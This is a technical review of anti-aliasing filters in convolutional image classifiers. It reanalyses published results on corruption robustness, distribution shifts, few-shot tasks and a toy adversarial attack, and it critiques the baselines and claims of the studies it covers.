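Zhang's unblurred ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.4. Adding a blur lowered it to 75.2 with the kernel [1,1], 73.7 with [1,2,1] and 73.4 with [1,4,6,4,1]. The longest kernel reduced the unnormalized average error, which is not divided by AlexNet's, from 60.6% to 58.1%. This drop, 2.4 points before rounding, is nearly three times the drop on clean images. The unblurred network was again the off-the-shelf PyTorch model, so some of the improvement could come from differences in training.

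Vasconcelos and colleagues report a much larger effect, but most of it comes from their choice of baseline. Their anti-aliased ResNet-50 has an mCE of 70.0, which they compare with 76.7 for the ResNet-50 in the original ImageNet-C results, a network trained with different code. An appendix lists an unblurred network from their own code with an mCE of 71.2. Against that baseline, the improvement is 1.2 points rather than 6.7.

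The table gives the corruption errors for the published network and four of their own. Lower is better.

| Corruption | Published, unblurred | Own code, unblurred, 180 epochs | Anti-aliased, 90 epochs | RandAugment, unblurred, 180 epochs | RandAugment, anti-aliased, 180 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 70 | 68 | 60 | 59 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 72 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
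| Impulse noise | 83 | 72 | 70 | 60 | 61 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 71 | 72 | 70 | 70 |
| Glass blur | 89 | 87 | 85 | 90 | 84 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 79 | 82 | 76 | 75 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 76 | 75 | 80 | 76 |
| Snow | 78 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 69 |
| Frost | 75 | 69 | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Fog | 66 | 51 | 50 | 44 | 41 |
| Brightness | 57 | 53 | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| Contrast | 71 | 66 | 66 | 57 | 55 |
| Elastic | 85 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
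| Pixelation | 77 | 81 | 81 | 86 | 82 |
| JPEG | 77 | 67 | 66 | 64 | 61 |
| **mCE** | 76.7 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| **Clean error** | 23.9% | 22.6% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 21.6% |

Fog is the clearest example of why the baseline matters. The anti-aliased network's corruption error is 16 points below the published network's, but the error of the unblurred network from the same code is already 15 points below it.

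The remaining difference in mCE, from 71.2 to 70.0, is not a fair comparison either. The plain network is listed among the 180-epoch models, and its clean error matches the 77.36% accuracy that Vasconcelos and colleagues report for 180 epochs, while the anti-aliased network trained for only 90. Longer training improved the plain network on clean images and probably on corrupted ones too, in which case the 1.2-point difference understates the filters' benefit. The paper doesn't settle this because it gives no mCE for a plain network after 90 epochs or for an anti-aliased one after 180 epochs without augmentation.

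A network with a blur only at max-pooling can serve as a rough substitute for the missing 90-epoch baseline. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as the plain network's, and its mCE was 72.0. If that single blur did no harm on corrupted images, the plain network's mCE would have been 72.0 or higher, and the full set of filters would have lowered mCE by at least 2 points.

The RandAugment networks allow a fair comparison, since the filtered and unfiltered versions both trained for 180 epochs with the same augmentation. Filtering lowered mCE by about 2 points, from 67.4 to 65.5 with ReLU and from 66.9 to 64.9 with the smooth Swish activation. Each score is the median of three training runs, with no measure of spread. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried four filter placements with each activation function, and all eight networks beat their unfiltered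 counterparts.

Much of this gain could reflect a better classifier overall. Two points of mCE correspond to about 1.5 percentage points of ordinary error on corrupted images, while the same filters reduced clean error by 1.2 points with ReLU and 0.7 with Swish. The improvement on corrupted images that should accompany a given improvement on clean ones is hard to predict. Among the unfiltered networks that Grabinski and colleagues tested for their ASAP paper, going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy by 6.3 points and corrupted accuracy by 6.4. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points and corrupted accuracy by 5.3. The ratio of corrupted to clean improvement from filtering falls between the ratios for those two steps, both here and in Zhang's results.

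Comparing two of Zhang's kernels gives better evidence of an effect beyond clean accuracy. The [1,1] and [1,2,1] networks both come from his training runs, so the baseline problem does not affect the comparison. Their clean accuracies are nearly equal (76.81% and 76.83%), but the network with the stronger blur, [1,2,1], has an mCE 1.4 points lower. This is only one pair of networks, and the stronger blur may help for reasons other than reduced aliasing.

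### The corruptions one by one

If the filters work by removing high frequencies, they should help most against corruptions that add them. Zhang's results fit this prediction well. With the five-weight kernel, error fell by 4.2 to 4.7 percentage points on the three kinds of noise, by 4.4 on pixelation and by 3.5 on JPEG compression. These five corruptions account for 58% of the total improvement. Error rose by 0.2 points on motion blur and by 0.05 on elastic stretching.

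Vasconcelos and colleagues found a different pattern. In the matched pair with RandAugment, the three noise scores changed by −1, 0 and +1. The largest improvement was on glass blur (6 points), followed by zoom blur and pixelation (4 each), then fog and JPEG compression (3 each). The pair with Swish improved by 1 or 2 points on noise and improved most on pixelation, by 6. RandAugment had already lowered the noise scores by 10 to 14 points, which may have left little for the filters to remove.

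Pixelation and motion blur are the exceptions in the 90-epoch network. It scores 81 on pixelation and 82 on motion blur, both worse than the published network's 77 and 78. The unblurred network also scores 81 on pixelation, so that difference comes from the code, but it scores 79 on motion blur, so the code explains only one of the four points there. In the matched pair with RandAugment, filtering instead improved motion blur by one point. The paper also says that filters combined with augmentation improve all 15 corruptions, but this is false for pixelation, on which the combined network scores 82 in the paper's own table.

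Frost also accounts for 7 of the 16 points by which the 90-epoch network beats the unblurred one, summed over all corruptions. The 90-epoch network's frost score of 62 may be partly luck, because no other filter placement tried at 90 epochs scored below 67, and with RandAugment the filters improved the frost score by only 2 points.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a network trained with aliasing may come to rely on the false patterns that aliasing produces. Its features would then change whenever a corruption altered the image's mix of frequencies, whether by adding detail or removing it. If so, filters should also help on blurred photographs, because blurring removes the fine detail that would have aliased. Defocus blur is a simple test because it mainly removes detail. Error on it fell by 1.1 percentage points in Zhang's experiment, and the corruption error did not change in either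 matched pair. The larger gains on glass and zoom blur fit the idea better, but those corruptions also displace or duplicate parts of the image. Overall, the evidence for the idea is weak.

Zhang also used ImageNet-P, a companion set of short clips in which a small perturbation changes from frame to frame. The test measures how often the predicted label changes between consecutive frames, so, like shift consistency, it measures stability rather than accuracy. The label changed in 7.9% of consecutive frame pairs for ResNet-50 without blur and in 6.9% with the five-weight blur. The blur reduced the rate of label changes by 22% for translations and 12% for Gaussian noise, but increased it by 4% for brightness changes.

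### How much noise each filter removes

Noise is white when each pixel's error is independent of the others and has the same variance, s². White noise has equal power at all frequencies. Plain stride-2 subsampling leaves the variance at s² because it doesn't change the errors in the pixels it keeps.

The central quarter of the frequency plane contains a noise variance of s²/4. The other three quarters contain 3s²/4, and subsampling folds all of it onto the centre, so three quarters of the noise variance in the smaller map comes from aliasing. An ideal filter removes exactly this part and leaves s²/4.

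For any other kernel, the remaining variance is s² times the sum of the squared weights. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a filter followed by subsampling. The squared weights of [1,2,1]/4 sum to (1 + 4 + 1)/16 = 0.375. Applying the kernel along both axes gives 0.375² ≈ 0.14, so the blur leaves a variance of about 0.14 s².

Some of the remaining noise was already below the new frequency limit, and the rest folded in from above it. All values below are multiples of s².

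| Filter before subsampling | Total noise left | From frequencies the small map can hold | From aliasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain stride 2) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| [1,1], average pooling | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| [1,2,1], BlurPool | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| [1,4,6,4,1], BlurPool | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| ASAP pooling | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Ideal cut, FLC pooling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

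Average pooling leaves as much noise as the ideal filter, but a third of that noise is aliased. The [1,2,1] blur leaves less noise than the ideal filter because it also halves the noise that would not have aliased. Smoothing a network's features can therefore make it more resistant to noise whether or not the smoothing removes more aliasing, so a better result on a noise test does not by itself show that aliasing has been reduced.

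At each frequency below the limit, smoothing weakens the image and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Smoothing still improves the overall ratio because most of a photograph's power is at low frequencies, where a small blur removes little, while white noise is spread evenly across frequencies.

The calculation applies to noise on an image that a filter then shrinks, but BlurPool operates on feature maps deeper in the network. By then, the first convolution has mixed neighbouring pixels, so their errors are no longer independent, and ReLU or max-pooling has changed their distribution. Strided convolutions with kernels larger than 1 by 1 may also have learned to filter out some of the noise. An extra blur should therefore help less than the table suggests.

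Zhang's noise results support this. With Gaussian noise, the error was 68.7% without a blur, 65.8% with [1,1] and 63.9% with [1,2,1]. The five-weight kernel should halve the remaining noise again, but the error rose to 64.3%, and it was also slightly higher than with [1,2,1] on shot and impulse noise. Past a certain point, either little noise is left to remove or the loss of useful detail cancels the benefit.

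### Noise tests on existing and retrained networks

The rule about squared weights comes from a wider study by Kim and colleagues of which design choices make a network resistant to Gaussian noise. They tested 1,174 pretrained networks from a public library on ImageNet images with and without added noise. They concluded that larger kernels in the first layer, smaller input images and average pooling help. A fourth finding, about how some networks rescale pixel values, is unrelated to filtering.

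Their proof about kernel size assumes that the first layer is a low-pass filter whose cutoff falls as the kernel grows. The noise variance that passes through is at most a constant divided by the square of the kernel's width, so doubling the width cuts that limit to a quarter. The same reasoning applies to filtering an image and shrinking it. If the noise was present before the image was shrunk, going from 384 to 224 pixels per side leaves about 34% of its variance.

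The evidence from pretrained networks is weaker than it looks, because Kim and colleagues judged robustness by how many places a network rose in the ranking once they added noise. They compared vision transformers, which first cut an image into square patches, so the patch size acts as the first layer's kernel size. One base-sized transformer with 16-pixel patches fell from 84.5% accuracy to 71.2% under noise and rose 65 places. Its counterpart with 32-pixel patches fell from 80.7% to 65.3%, yet rose 327 places. By this measure the second network is more robust, even though it lost more accuracy and was less accurate under noise.

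The finding on image size has better support. In another transformer with 16-pixel patches, larger images raised clean accuracy from 79.2% to 81.1% but lowered accuracy under noise from 62.2% to 60.2%. This fits the filtering argument, although networks for different image sizes may also have been trained differently.

The experiments on pooling are more informative, because Kim and colleagues trained the networks themselves. They changed only the pooling layer near the input of a ResNet-50, comparing the usual max-pooling with plain subsampling and average pooling on five smaller datasets. The figures are test accuracies under Gaussian noise, averaged over five runs.

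| Dataset | Max-pooling | Plain subsampling | Average pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling was best on every dataset, though on birds the difference was within the variation between runs. The relevant comparison is with plain subsampling, because average pooling is subsampling with a low-pass filter added. Max-pooling also biases the output upward when the input is noisy. If the values in a window are equal apart from noise, the maximum selects the largest error, so the output is too high on average. Training on clean images does not train the network to correct for this.

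These gains do not come from better clean accuracy. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling in a ResNet-50-D, a ResNet-50 variant with a modified first layer and average pooling in its skip connections, raised accuracy under noise from 44.0% to 49.3%, averaged over the five datasets, while clean accuracy fell from 77.3% to 77.0%. This is much clearer evidence than the ImageNet-C results that a filter can improve resistance to noise in particular.

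The gain came almost entirely from the layer near the input. Kim and colleagues also tested average pooling at every downsampling step. Compared with average pooling near the input alone, this changed accuracy under noise from 46.2% to 46.0% in the standard ResNet-50, from 49.3% to 50.7% in ResNet-50-D and from 51.6% to 51.7% in the deeper ResNet-101-D. If aliasing throughout the network caused the sensitivity to noise, filtering the later layers should have helped more. A simpler explanation, based on the noise calculation, is that once an early layer has averaged out most of the noise, little remains for later filters to remove.

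On ImageNet, the important place to blur seems to be the strided skip connections instead. When Vasconcelos and colleagues blurred only there, the corruption errors for the three kinds of noise were 68, 70 and 70, compared with 70, 72 and 73 when they blurred only at max-pooling. But they kept the maximum and added a blur, whereas Kim and colleagues removed the maximum. The advantage of average pooling near the input may therefore come as much from removing max-pooling as from the filter.

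### Wavelets and cuts in the spectrum

Two other designs are explicitly meant to resist corruptions. WaveCNet (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses wavelet pooling. With the Haar wavelet, it should leave a quarter of any white noise, as average pooling does. Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021) vary the blur's strength with layer depth. They also replace the activation function with one designed to reduce aliasing, which makes it harder to tell which change causes any improvement.

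FLC pooling is a purer test because it removes all aliasing at the downsampling step and leaves other frequencies unchanged. Grabinski and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18, a small ResNet variant, on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and tested it on corrupted copies of the test images. Average accuracy over all corruptions and severities was 74.4% without FLC pooling and 74.7% with it. With only one pair of networks, that difference is too small to mean much.

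The later ASAP paper reports larger gains, measured as accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For that paper, Grabinski and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds.

| Network | Unfiltered | FLC pooling | ASAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 76.9% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.1% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.6% |

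In the second paper, FLC pooling improved the PreAct-ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 in the first. The training differed, and the second paper's unfiltered network was less accurate on clean images (92.9% against 95.1%), so the benefit seems to depend on the training recipe. FLC pooling did not change clean accuracy in the second paper, so the gain does not come from a generally better classifier. The gains in the first three networks are also too large to be chance, given standard deviations of about half a point. These results are the best evidence that removing aliasing without additional smoothing can help on corrupted images.

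FLC pooling already achieves most of the improvement in the table, and ASAP is ahead of it by 0.1 to 0.6 points. This does not support the ASAP paper's abstract, according to which FLC pooling lacks robustness to common corruptions and ASAP provides it. By the noise calculation, ASAP leaves half as much white noise as FLC pooling, so the difference would probably be larger if noise reduction were the main source of the gains.

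On ImageNet-C, the improvements look dramatic. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Clean, unfiltered | Clean, ASAP | Corrupted, unfiltered | Corrupted, FLC pooling | Corrupted, ASAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 69.56 | 69.53 | 34.37 | 40.19 | 40.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.85 | 77.12 | 40.80 | 50.51 | 50.76 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.25 | 78.11 | 46.09 | 52.91 | 53.13 |
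| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 78.29 | 79.68 | 45.23 | 48.48 | 48.99 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.36 | 66.83 | 34.13 | 34.70 | 35.10 |

ASAP raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by 10 points, four times the gain from Zhang's blur. But Grabinski and colleagues used PyTorch's pretrained weights for the unfiltered networks and trained only the filtered ones, once each, following the procedures recommended by each network's designers. The two unblurred ResNet-50s in Vasconcelos and colleagues' table differ by 5.5 points of mCE, or about 4.4 percentage points of error, so training differences could account for a large part of the 10 points.

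The gains also vary irregularly across networks. Wide ResNet-50-2 has the same depth as ResNet-50 but gained less than 4 points. MobileNet-v2 gained 1 point on corrupted images and lost 4.5 on clean ones, although Zhang had found that blurring raised its clean accuracy. Retraining the unfiltered networks would show whether the loss comes from the pooling or the training. ASAP again did better than FLC pooling, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. That comparison is fairer because the researchers trained both versions.

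FLC pooling's effect after adversarial training depends on the network. Grabinski and colleagues trained networks on FGSM attacks and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. FLC pooling raised the accuracy of PreAct-ResNet-18 from 71.8% to 76.2%, but lowered that of a larger network, WRN-28-10, from 77.3% to 75.4%. The substantial boost they describe for the larger network holds only against a version that scored 72.6%, whose training they stopped early to preserve its robustness to attacks.

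In networks trained with FGSM, FLC pooling raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 41.2% to 44.2%. Clean accuracy rose by almost as much, from 51.9% to 54.7%, so most of that gain may reflect better overall accuracy rather than greater resistance to corruption.

### Filters next to data augmentation

Changing the training images usually improves corruption robustness more than adding filters does. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that RandAugment lowered their networks' mCE by 3.8 points, from 71.2 to 67.4, and that adding the filters lowered it by another 1.9. They excluded augmentations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness because these overlap with the test corruptions.

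Their comparison also includes results from other groups. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image, has an mCE of 68.4. ANT, which trains the classifier on noise from a second network that learns to cause errors, has an mCE of 63.0. The published unblurred network, at 76.7, may not be the right baseline for either, for the same reason as before. But ANT's advantage is too large to dismiss, especially on noise, where its corruption errors are 39 or 40, against 80 to 83 for the published network. Both networks have a clean error of 23.9%, so better clean accuracy cannot explain the difference.

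ANT helps much less on other corruptions. On fog it scores 68, slightly worse than the published network, while the anti-aliased network with RandAugment scores 41. Most of that lead comes from the code and the augmentation, and the filters contributed only 3 points. Across all 15 corruptions, the anti-aliased network with RandAugment beats ANT on 7, or on 9 when it also uses Swish.

Filters and RandAugment seem to complement each other. RandAugment helped greatly with noise but worsened results on glass blur by 3 points, zoom blur by 4 and pixelation by 5. Adding the filters improved results on the same three by 6, 4 and 4 points, which cancelled most or all of the harm. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that augmentation cannot teach a network to prevent aliasing where its layers have no room for a low-pass filter. The results fit this conclusion, but they could also mean that RandAugment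 makes networks rely more on fine texture, which any blur would counteract.

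## Other distribution shifts: new test sets, renditions and few-shot tasks

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a network learned from and the images it has to classify. ImageNet-C creates one by altering photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) distinguishes such synthetic shifts from natural ones, which use only unmodified images. ImageNet-V2, for example, is a 2019 test set made by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's original one. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet VID consists of video frames. These images have no added noise for a low-pass filter to remove, so a gain on them would be better evidence that anti-aliased networks learn more general features.

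### Predicting shifted accuracy from clean accuracy

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks and found that accuracy on ordinary test images predicts accuracy on most natural shifts very well. They therefore measure effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a network's clean accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from its clean accuracy. To find β, they fit a straight line to 78 standard networks, leaving out any that had extra training data or a design meant to add robustness. The line is straight only after a transformation that turns each accuracy p into its logit, which *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) writes as ln(p) − ln(1 − p). On ImageNet-V2, the fit is almost perfect.

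For example, EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million extra images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts that its accuracy will drop by 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, to 79.7%. It actually dropped by 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so the network's effective robustness is 1.1 points. Few networks in the study did better, and the highest value Taori and colleagues mention for ImageNet-V2 is 2.1 points.

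Effective robustness can rise even when a network becomes less accurate on both the original and the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure the change in accuracy on the shifted images, and count an intervention as useful only if both measures improve.

### BlurPool on ImageNet-V2

The 204 networks include the nine that Zhang tested, without a filter and with each of his three kernels. The table gives their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, in percentage points.

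| Network | No blur | [1,1] | [1,2,1] | [1,4,6,4,1] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| VGG16 | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | −0.09 | +0.13 | +0.50 | −0.40 |
| ResNet-18 | +0.46 | −0.09 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| ResNet-34 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.77 | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.53 |
| ResNet-101 | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
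| DenseNet-121 | +0.13 | +0.41 | −0.35 | +0.13 |
| MobileNet-v2 | −0.13 | −0.56 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| **Average** | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.12 |

The filters had no visible effect. The averages are almost the same, and the differences within each row look like noise, since unfiltered ResNet-50s with standard training range from −0.77 to +0.31 in the same study. BlurPool's gain in clean accuracy therefore carries over to newly collected photographs about as well as any other gain in clean accuracy.

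BlurPool did raise accuracy on the study's 38 corruptions in eight of the same nine networks, averaged over the three kernels. ResNet-18 gained almost 2 points on the corruptions, while its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 fell by 0.5 to 1 point. Across all the non-standard networks, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

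### Renditions, and the filters placed by theory

BlurPool may be a poor test of anti-aliasing if, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, it removes detail in the wrong places. They compared it with their ResNet-50, which filters only where the layers cannot learn to filter well themselves. The predicted column is estimated from a line, on the logit scale, between the unfiltered network and the point that the trend gives for EfficientNet-L2.

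| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-V2, predicted | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 76.7% | 64.6% | (reference) | 24.4% |
| BlurPool | 77.2% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 24.1% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 77.5% | 65.2% | 65.6% | 25.2% |

On ImageNet-V2, both filtered networks gained slightly less than expected from their clean accuracy. The shortfalls are too small to be meaningful, but neither network shows an additional gain that could be attributed to robustness.

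The ImageNet-R result is harder to judge because Taori and colleagues fit the trend using clean accuracy on only the 200 classes that ImageNet-R shares with ImageNet, and Vasconcelos and colleagues do not report that figure. Their network gained 0.8 points on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, so better clean accuracy could explain much or all of the ImageNet-R gain. The baseline is also uncertain by 0.2 points, because it is 24.2% in their text and 24.4% in their table.

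BlurPool scored below the unfiltered network on ImageNet-R despite its higher clean accuracy. If aliasing were a major reason networks fail on renditions, BlurPool should have helped too. Vasconcelos and colleagues speculate that their filters help because renditions contain many high-frequency patterns. But *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) points out that some of these images lack the natural textures that networks rely on, which would be a problem with or without aliasing. The difference between the two filtered networks could also come from BlurPool discarding more detail, or from chance, since these results are reported without the spread across training runs.

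The 2021 paper's introduction also lists ImageNet-Vid, ObjectNet (objects photographed in varied scenes) and Stylized-ImageNet (ImageNet images redrawn in other styles) among the test sets. The paper gives no results on them, so it is unclear whether the small gains on the two reported sets are typical.

### Video frames

Zou and colleagues tested their ResNet-101s on ImageNet VID without training on any video. They drew three random frames from each of 1,315 validation videos and counted a prediction as correct if it matched any labelled object in the frame. ImageNet VID has 30 classes, which correspond to 284 ImageNet classes.

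| Filter | ImageNet accuracy | Shift consistency | ImageNet VID accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.7% | 90.6% | 67.6% |
| Fixed, 3 by 3 | 78.4% | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed, 5 by 5 | 77.7% | 91.8% | 67.0% |
| Adaptive, 3 by 3 | 79.0% | 91.8% | 69.9% |
| Adaptive, 5 by 5 | 78.6% | 92.2% | 69.1% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the filters help because they make the network less sensitive to shifts, and objects shift naturally from frame to frame in a video. Their results do not fit this explanation well. The fixed 5-by-5 filter and the adaptive 3-by-3 filter have the same shift consistency, but the fixed filter lowered accuracy on video frames by 0.6 points and the adaptive filter raised it by 2.3.

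Clean accuracy is a much better predictor. The three filters that raised it gained about 1.7 points on video frames for every point on ImageNet, and the one that left it unchanged gained nothing on the frames. Without ordinary networks tested on the same frames, we can't tell whether 1.7 is more than usual. The differences are also uncertain, because each accuracy was measured on fewer than 4,000 frames and has a standard error of at least 0.7 points.

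Random frames test the suggestion only indirectly. Taori and colleagues used a stricter test on a related set of videos, in which a network gets credit only if it classifies a frame and up to 20 similar neighbours correctly. They single out adversarially trained networks and EfficientNet-L2 as exceptions to the trend, but not the BlurPool networks.

A recent experiment with artificial shifts shows how one could separate the effect of shift invariance from that of removing aliasing. *Alias-Free ViT* compares three versions of a vision transformer on ImageNet, counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every shift tried. With whole-pixel shifts, accuracy was 70.9% for the ordinary network and 81.3% for both the alias-free network and a version that still aliases but moves its subsampling grid with the image. With half-pixel shifts included, the alias-free network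 scored 81.1% and the moving-grid version 78.2%. Testing the same three networks on video frames would show whether this advantage matters for real motion.

### Few-shot tasks: aliasing or lost resolution

In few-shot classification, a network must learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Meta-Dataset collects such tasks from different sources, including images of birds, fungi, aircraft and handwritten characters. Vasconcelos and colleagues modified SUR, a method that trains a separate ResNet-18 on each of eight datasets. For each new task, SUR sets a weight for each network's features, then assigns an image to the class whose examples have the closest average features.

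Among the methods that train on all the sources, the modified SUR had the best average rank, 1.65, compared with 2.40 for the next best and 3.40 for the original SUR. However, besides blurring the strided skip connections, it also replaces ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, and removes the stride from the first convolution. The table gives average test accuracy with the three-weight blur. The baseline is a rerun of SUR, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had fixed a bug in its code.

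| Version of SUR | Eight datasets used in training | Five other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 76.7% | 62.1% |
| GELU only | 78.2% | 63.7% |
| Blur and no first stride | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| All three changes | 80.7% | 65.4% |

GELU accounts for a good part of the improvement. The blur's own contribution may be small, but it is unknown because every version with the blur also changes the stride. In a separate validation test on the eight datasets, removing the first stride raised average accuracy by 2.6 points, from 75.27% to 77.86%. In the table, blur and stride removal together also gained 2.6 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests use different classes and combine the networks differently.

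Results on the five other datasets are mixed. With the blur and no first stride, accuracy rose by almost 4 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but fell by about 1 point on handwritten digits and slightly on traffic signs and COCO images. A seven-weight blur lowered the average over the five to 60.7%, below the baseline. These results come from the 2020 version of the work by Vasconcelos and colleagues and contradict its conclusion that anti-aliasing did not degrade performance in any of their experiments.

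The gain from removing the stride depended on how SUR had resized the images to 84 by 84 pixels. Shrinking a large photograph leaves a lot of detail near the finest scale the pixel grid can represent, and a stride of 2 then aliases or loses that detail. On two sets that SUR had shrunk heavily, removing the stride raised accuracy from 70.9% to 75.4% for birds and from 65.8% to 71.0% for fungi. On the two sets of drawings, which SUR had not shrunk much, accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

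Aliasing and lost resolution could explain this pattern equally well, because removing the stride stops high frequencies from aliasing and also keeps the fine detail they carry. Keeping the stride but adding a three-weight blur before the first convolution gave 76.96% accuracy, about two thirds of the way from the baseline to the network without the stride. Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that blurring reduces aliasing but can't preserve all the information that subsampling loses.

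Attributing two thirds of the gain to aliasing and one third to resolution is unreliable, because the same blur placed after the convolution lowered accuracy to 74.18%, below the baseline. As in the ResNet-50 experiments, the two orders should give nearly the same network, yet their accuracies differ by 2.8 points, more than the whole effect of removing the stride. Either the two versions differed in some other way or results vary a lot between training runs. Removing the stride also makes later feature maps larger, and the extra computation could help too.

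### Two hypotheses and the band-removal experiment

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose two ways aliasing could harm generalization. The first, mentioned earlier in connection with common corruptions, is that a network learns cues that depend on aliasing artifacts, and these cues fail when an image's mix of frequencies changes. The second is that aliasing corrupts useful features as the network subsamples them, so the network never learns to use them.

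These hypotheses predict different patterns of gains. Vasconcelos and colleagues noted in 2020 that ImageNet's training and test images have the same resolution and compression format, so cues based on artifacts should work on both. If such cues were the main problem, filters would help mostly on images with unusual spectra, whereas if aliasing hid useful features, filters would also help on ordinary test images.

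The results so far fit the second pattern better. Filters raised clean accuracy on ImageNet, and the gains on ImageNet-V2 and video frames roughly followed the clean gains. Even on ImageNet-C, where the spectra do change, there is little sign of an additional benefit. In the 2020 version, an unfiltered network trained for 90 epochs had an mCE of 71.4, against 70.0 for the filtered one. The difference is about 1 percentage point of ordinary error, the same as the drop in clean error. (A network with a blur only at max-pooling had an mCE of 72.0, so that blur seems to have done slight harm.) However, anything that improves a classifier in general would produce this pattern, including benefits of blurring unrelated to aliasing.

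The band-removal experiment was meant to test the second hypothesis more closely. Vasconcelos and colleagues divided the frequency spectrum of the test images into 16 bands and removed one band at a time. The filtered ResNet-50 outperformed the plain one whichever band was missing, and using 8 or 32 bands gave similar results. The network trained with RandAugment alone did clearly worse than the plain one when middle frequencies were missing, which they connect to earlier evidence that augmentation makes networks rely more on texture. Adding the filters to the RandAugment network removed this weakness.

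Deleting a frequency band measures how much a network depends on that band, so the filtered network's consistent lead does not show that it uses more of the spectrum. If it had learned to use features in a band that the plain network could not, deleting that band should hurt it more and shrink its lead. Under the first hypothesis, the lead should grow, at least for bands that alias, because deleting them would remove artifacts that only the plain network relies on. Each lead should therefore be compared with the 0.4-point lead on intact images, but Vasconcelos and colleagues do not make that comparison.

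Even then, results for the highest frequency bands would be inconclusive, because both networks begin with the same kind of strided 7-by-7 convolution and no added filter. The finest detail in a photograph can alias at that step in either network. The added filters act only on later feature maps, where many of the high frequencies come from ReLU and not directly from the photograph.

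## The argument that aliasing causes adversarial vulnerability

An attacker can choose which frequencies to add to an image, so a layer that folds high frequencies into low ones might do more harm under attack than on ordinary images. In *Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks* (2022), Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper found that networks trained to resist attacks alias less than ordinary ones. In a longer journal version, *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs* (2022), they hypothesize that aliasing is one of the main reasons convolutional networks are vulnerable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba claim, more cautiously, that adversarial perturbations exist partly because of aliasing.

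The argument has four premises:

1. A perturbation small enough for the attacker's budget can carry a lot of energy at high frequencies.
2. Subsampling without a filter turns that energy into a low-frequency signal.
3. Later layers treat the false signal as part of the image.
4. Real attacks exploit this route.

If all four premises are true, removing aliasing should remove some adversarial examples. Arithmetic can settle most of the first two, but the other two concern trained networks, so they need experiments.

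### A toy attack on one strided filter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba attack a single-layer system that applies the difference filter [1,−1] horizontally with stride 2. They multiply a target picture by a checkerboard of +e and −e and add the result to the input image. With e = 16/255, the input looks unchanged to a person, but the layer's output changes completely.

An example with one row of pixels and a uniform target shows why. The perturbation is then +e, −e, +e, −e and so on. If the filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbor from that pixel, its output is +2e, −2e, +2e, −2e and so on, and stride 2 keeps only the +2e values.

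A difference filter measures how fast brightness rises, so a constant output of 2e matches what a real ramp would produce if it brightened by 32/255 per pixel, going from black to white in about eight pixels. A real ramp within the attacker's budget could rise only from −e to +e over the whole row. On a 32-pixel row, that ramp would produce an output of 2e/31, so the aliased pattern produces the same output as a ramp 31 times steeper.

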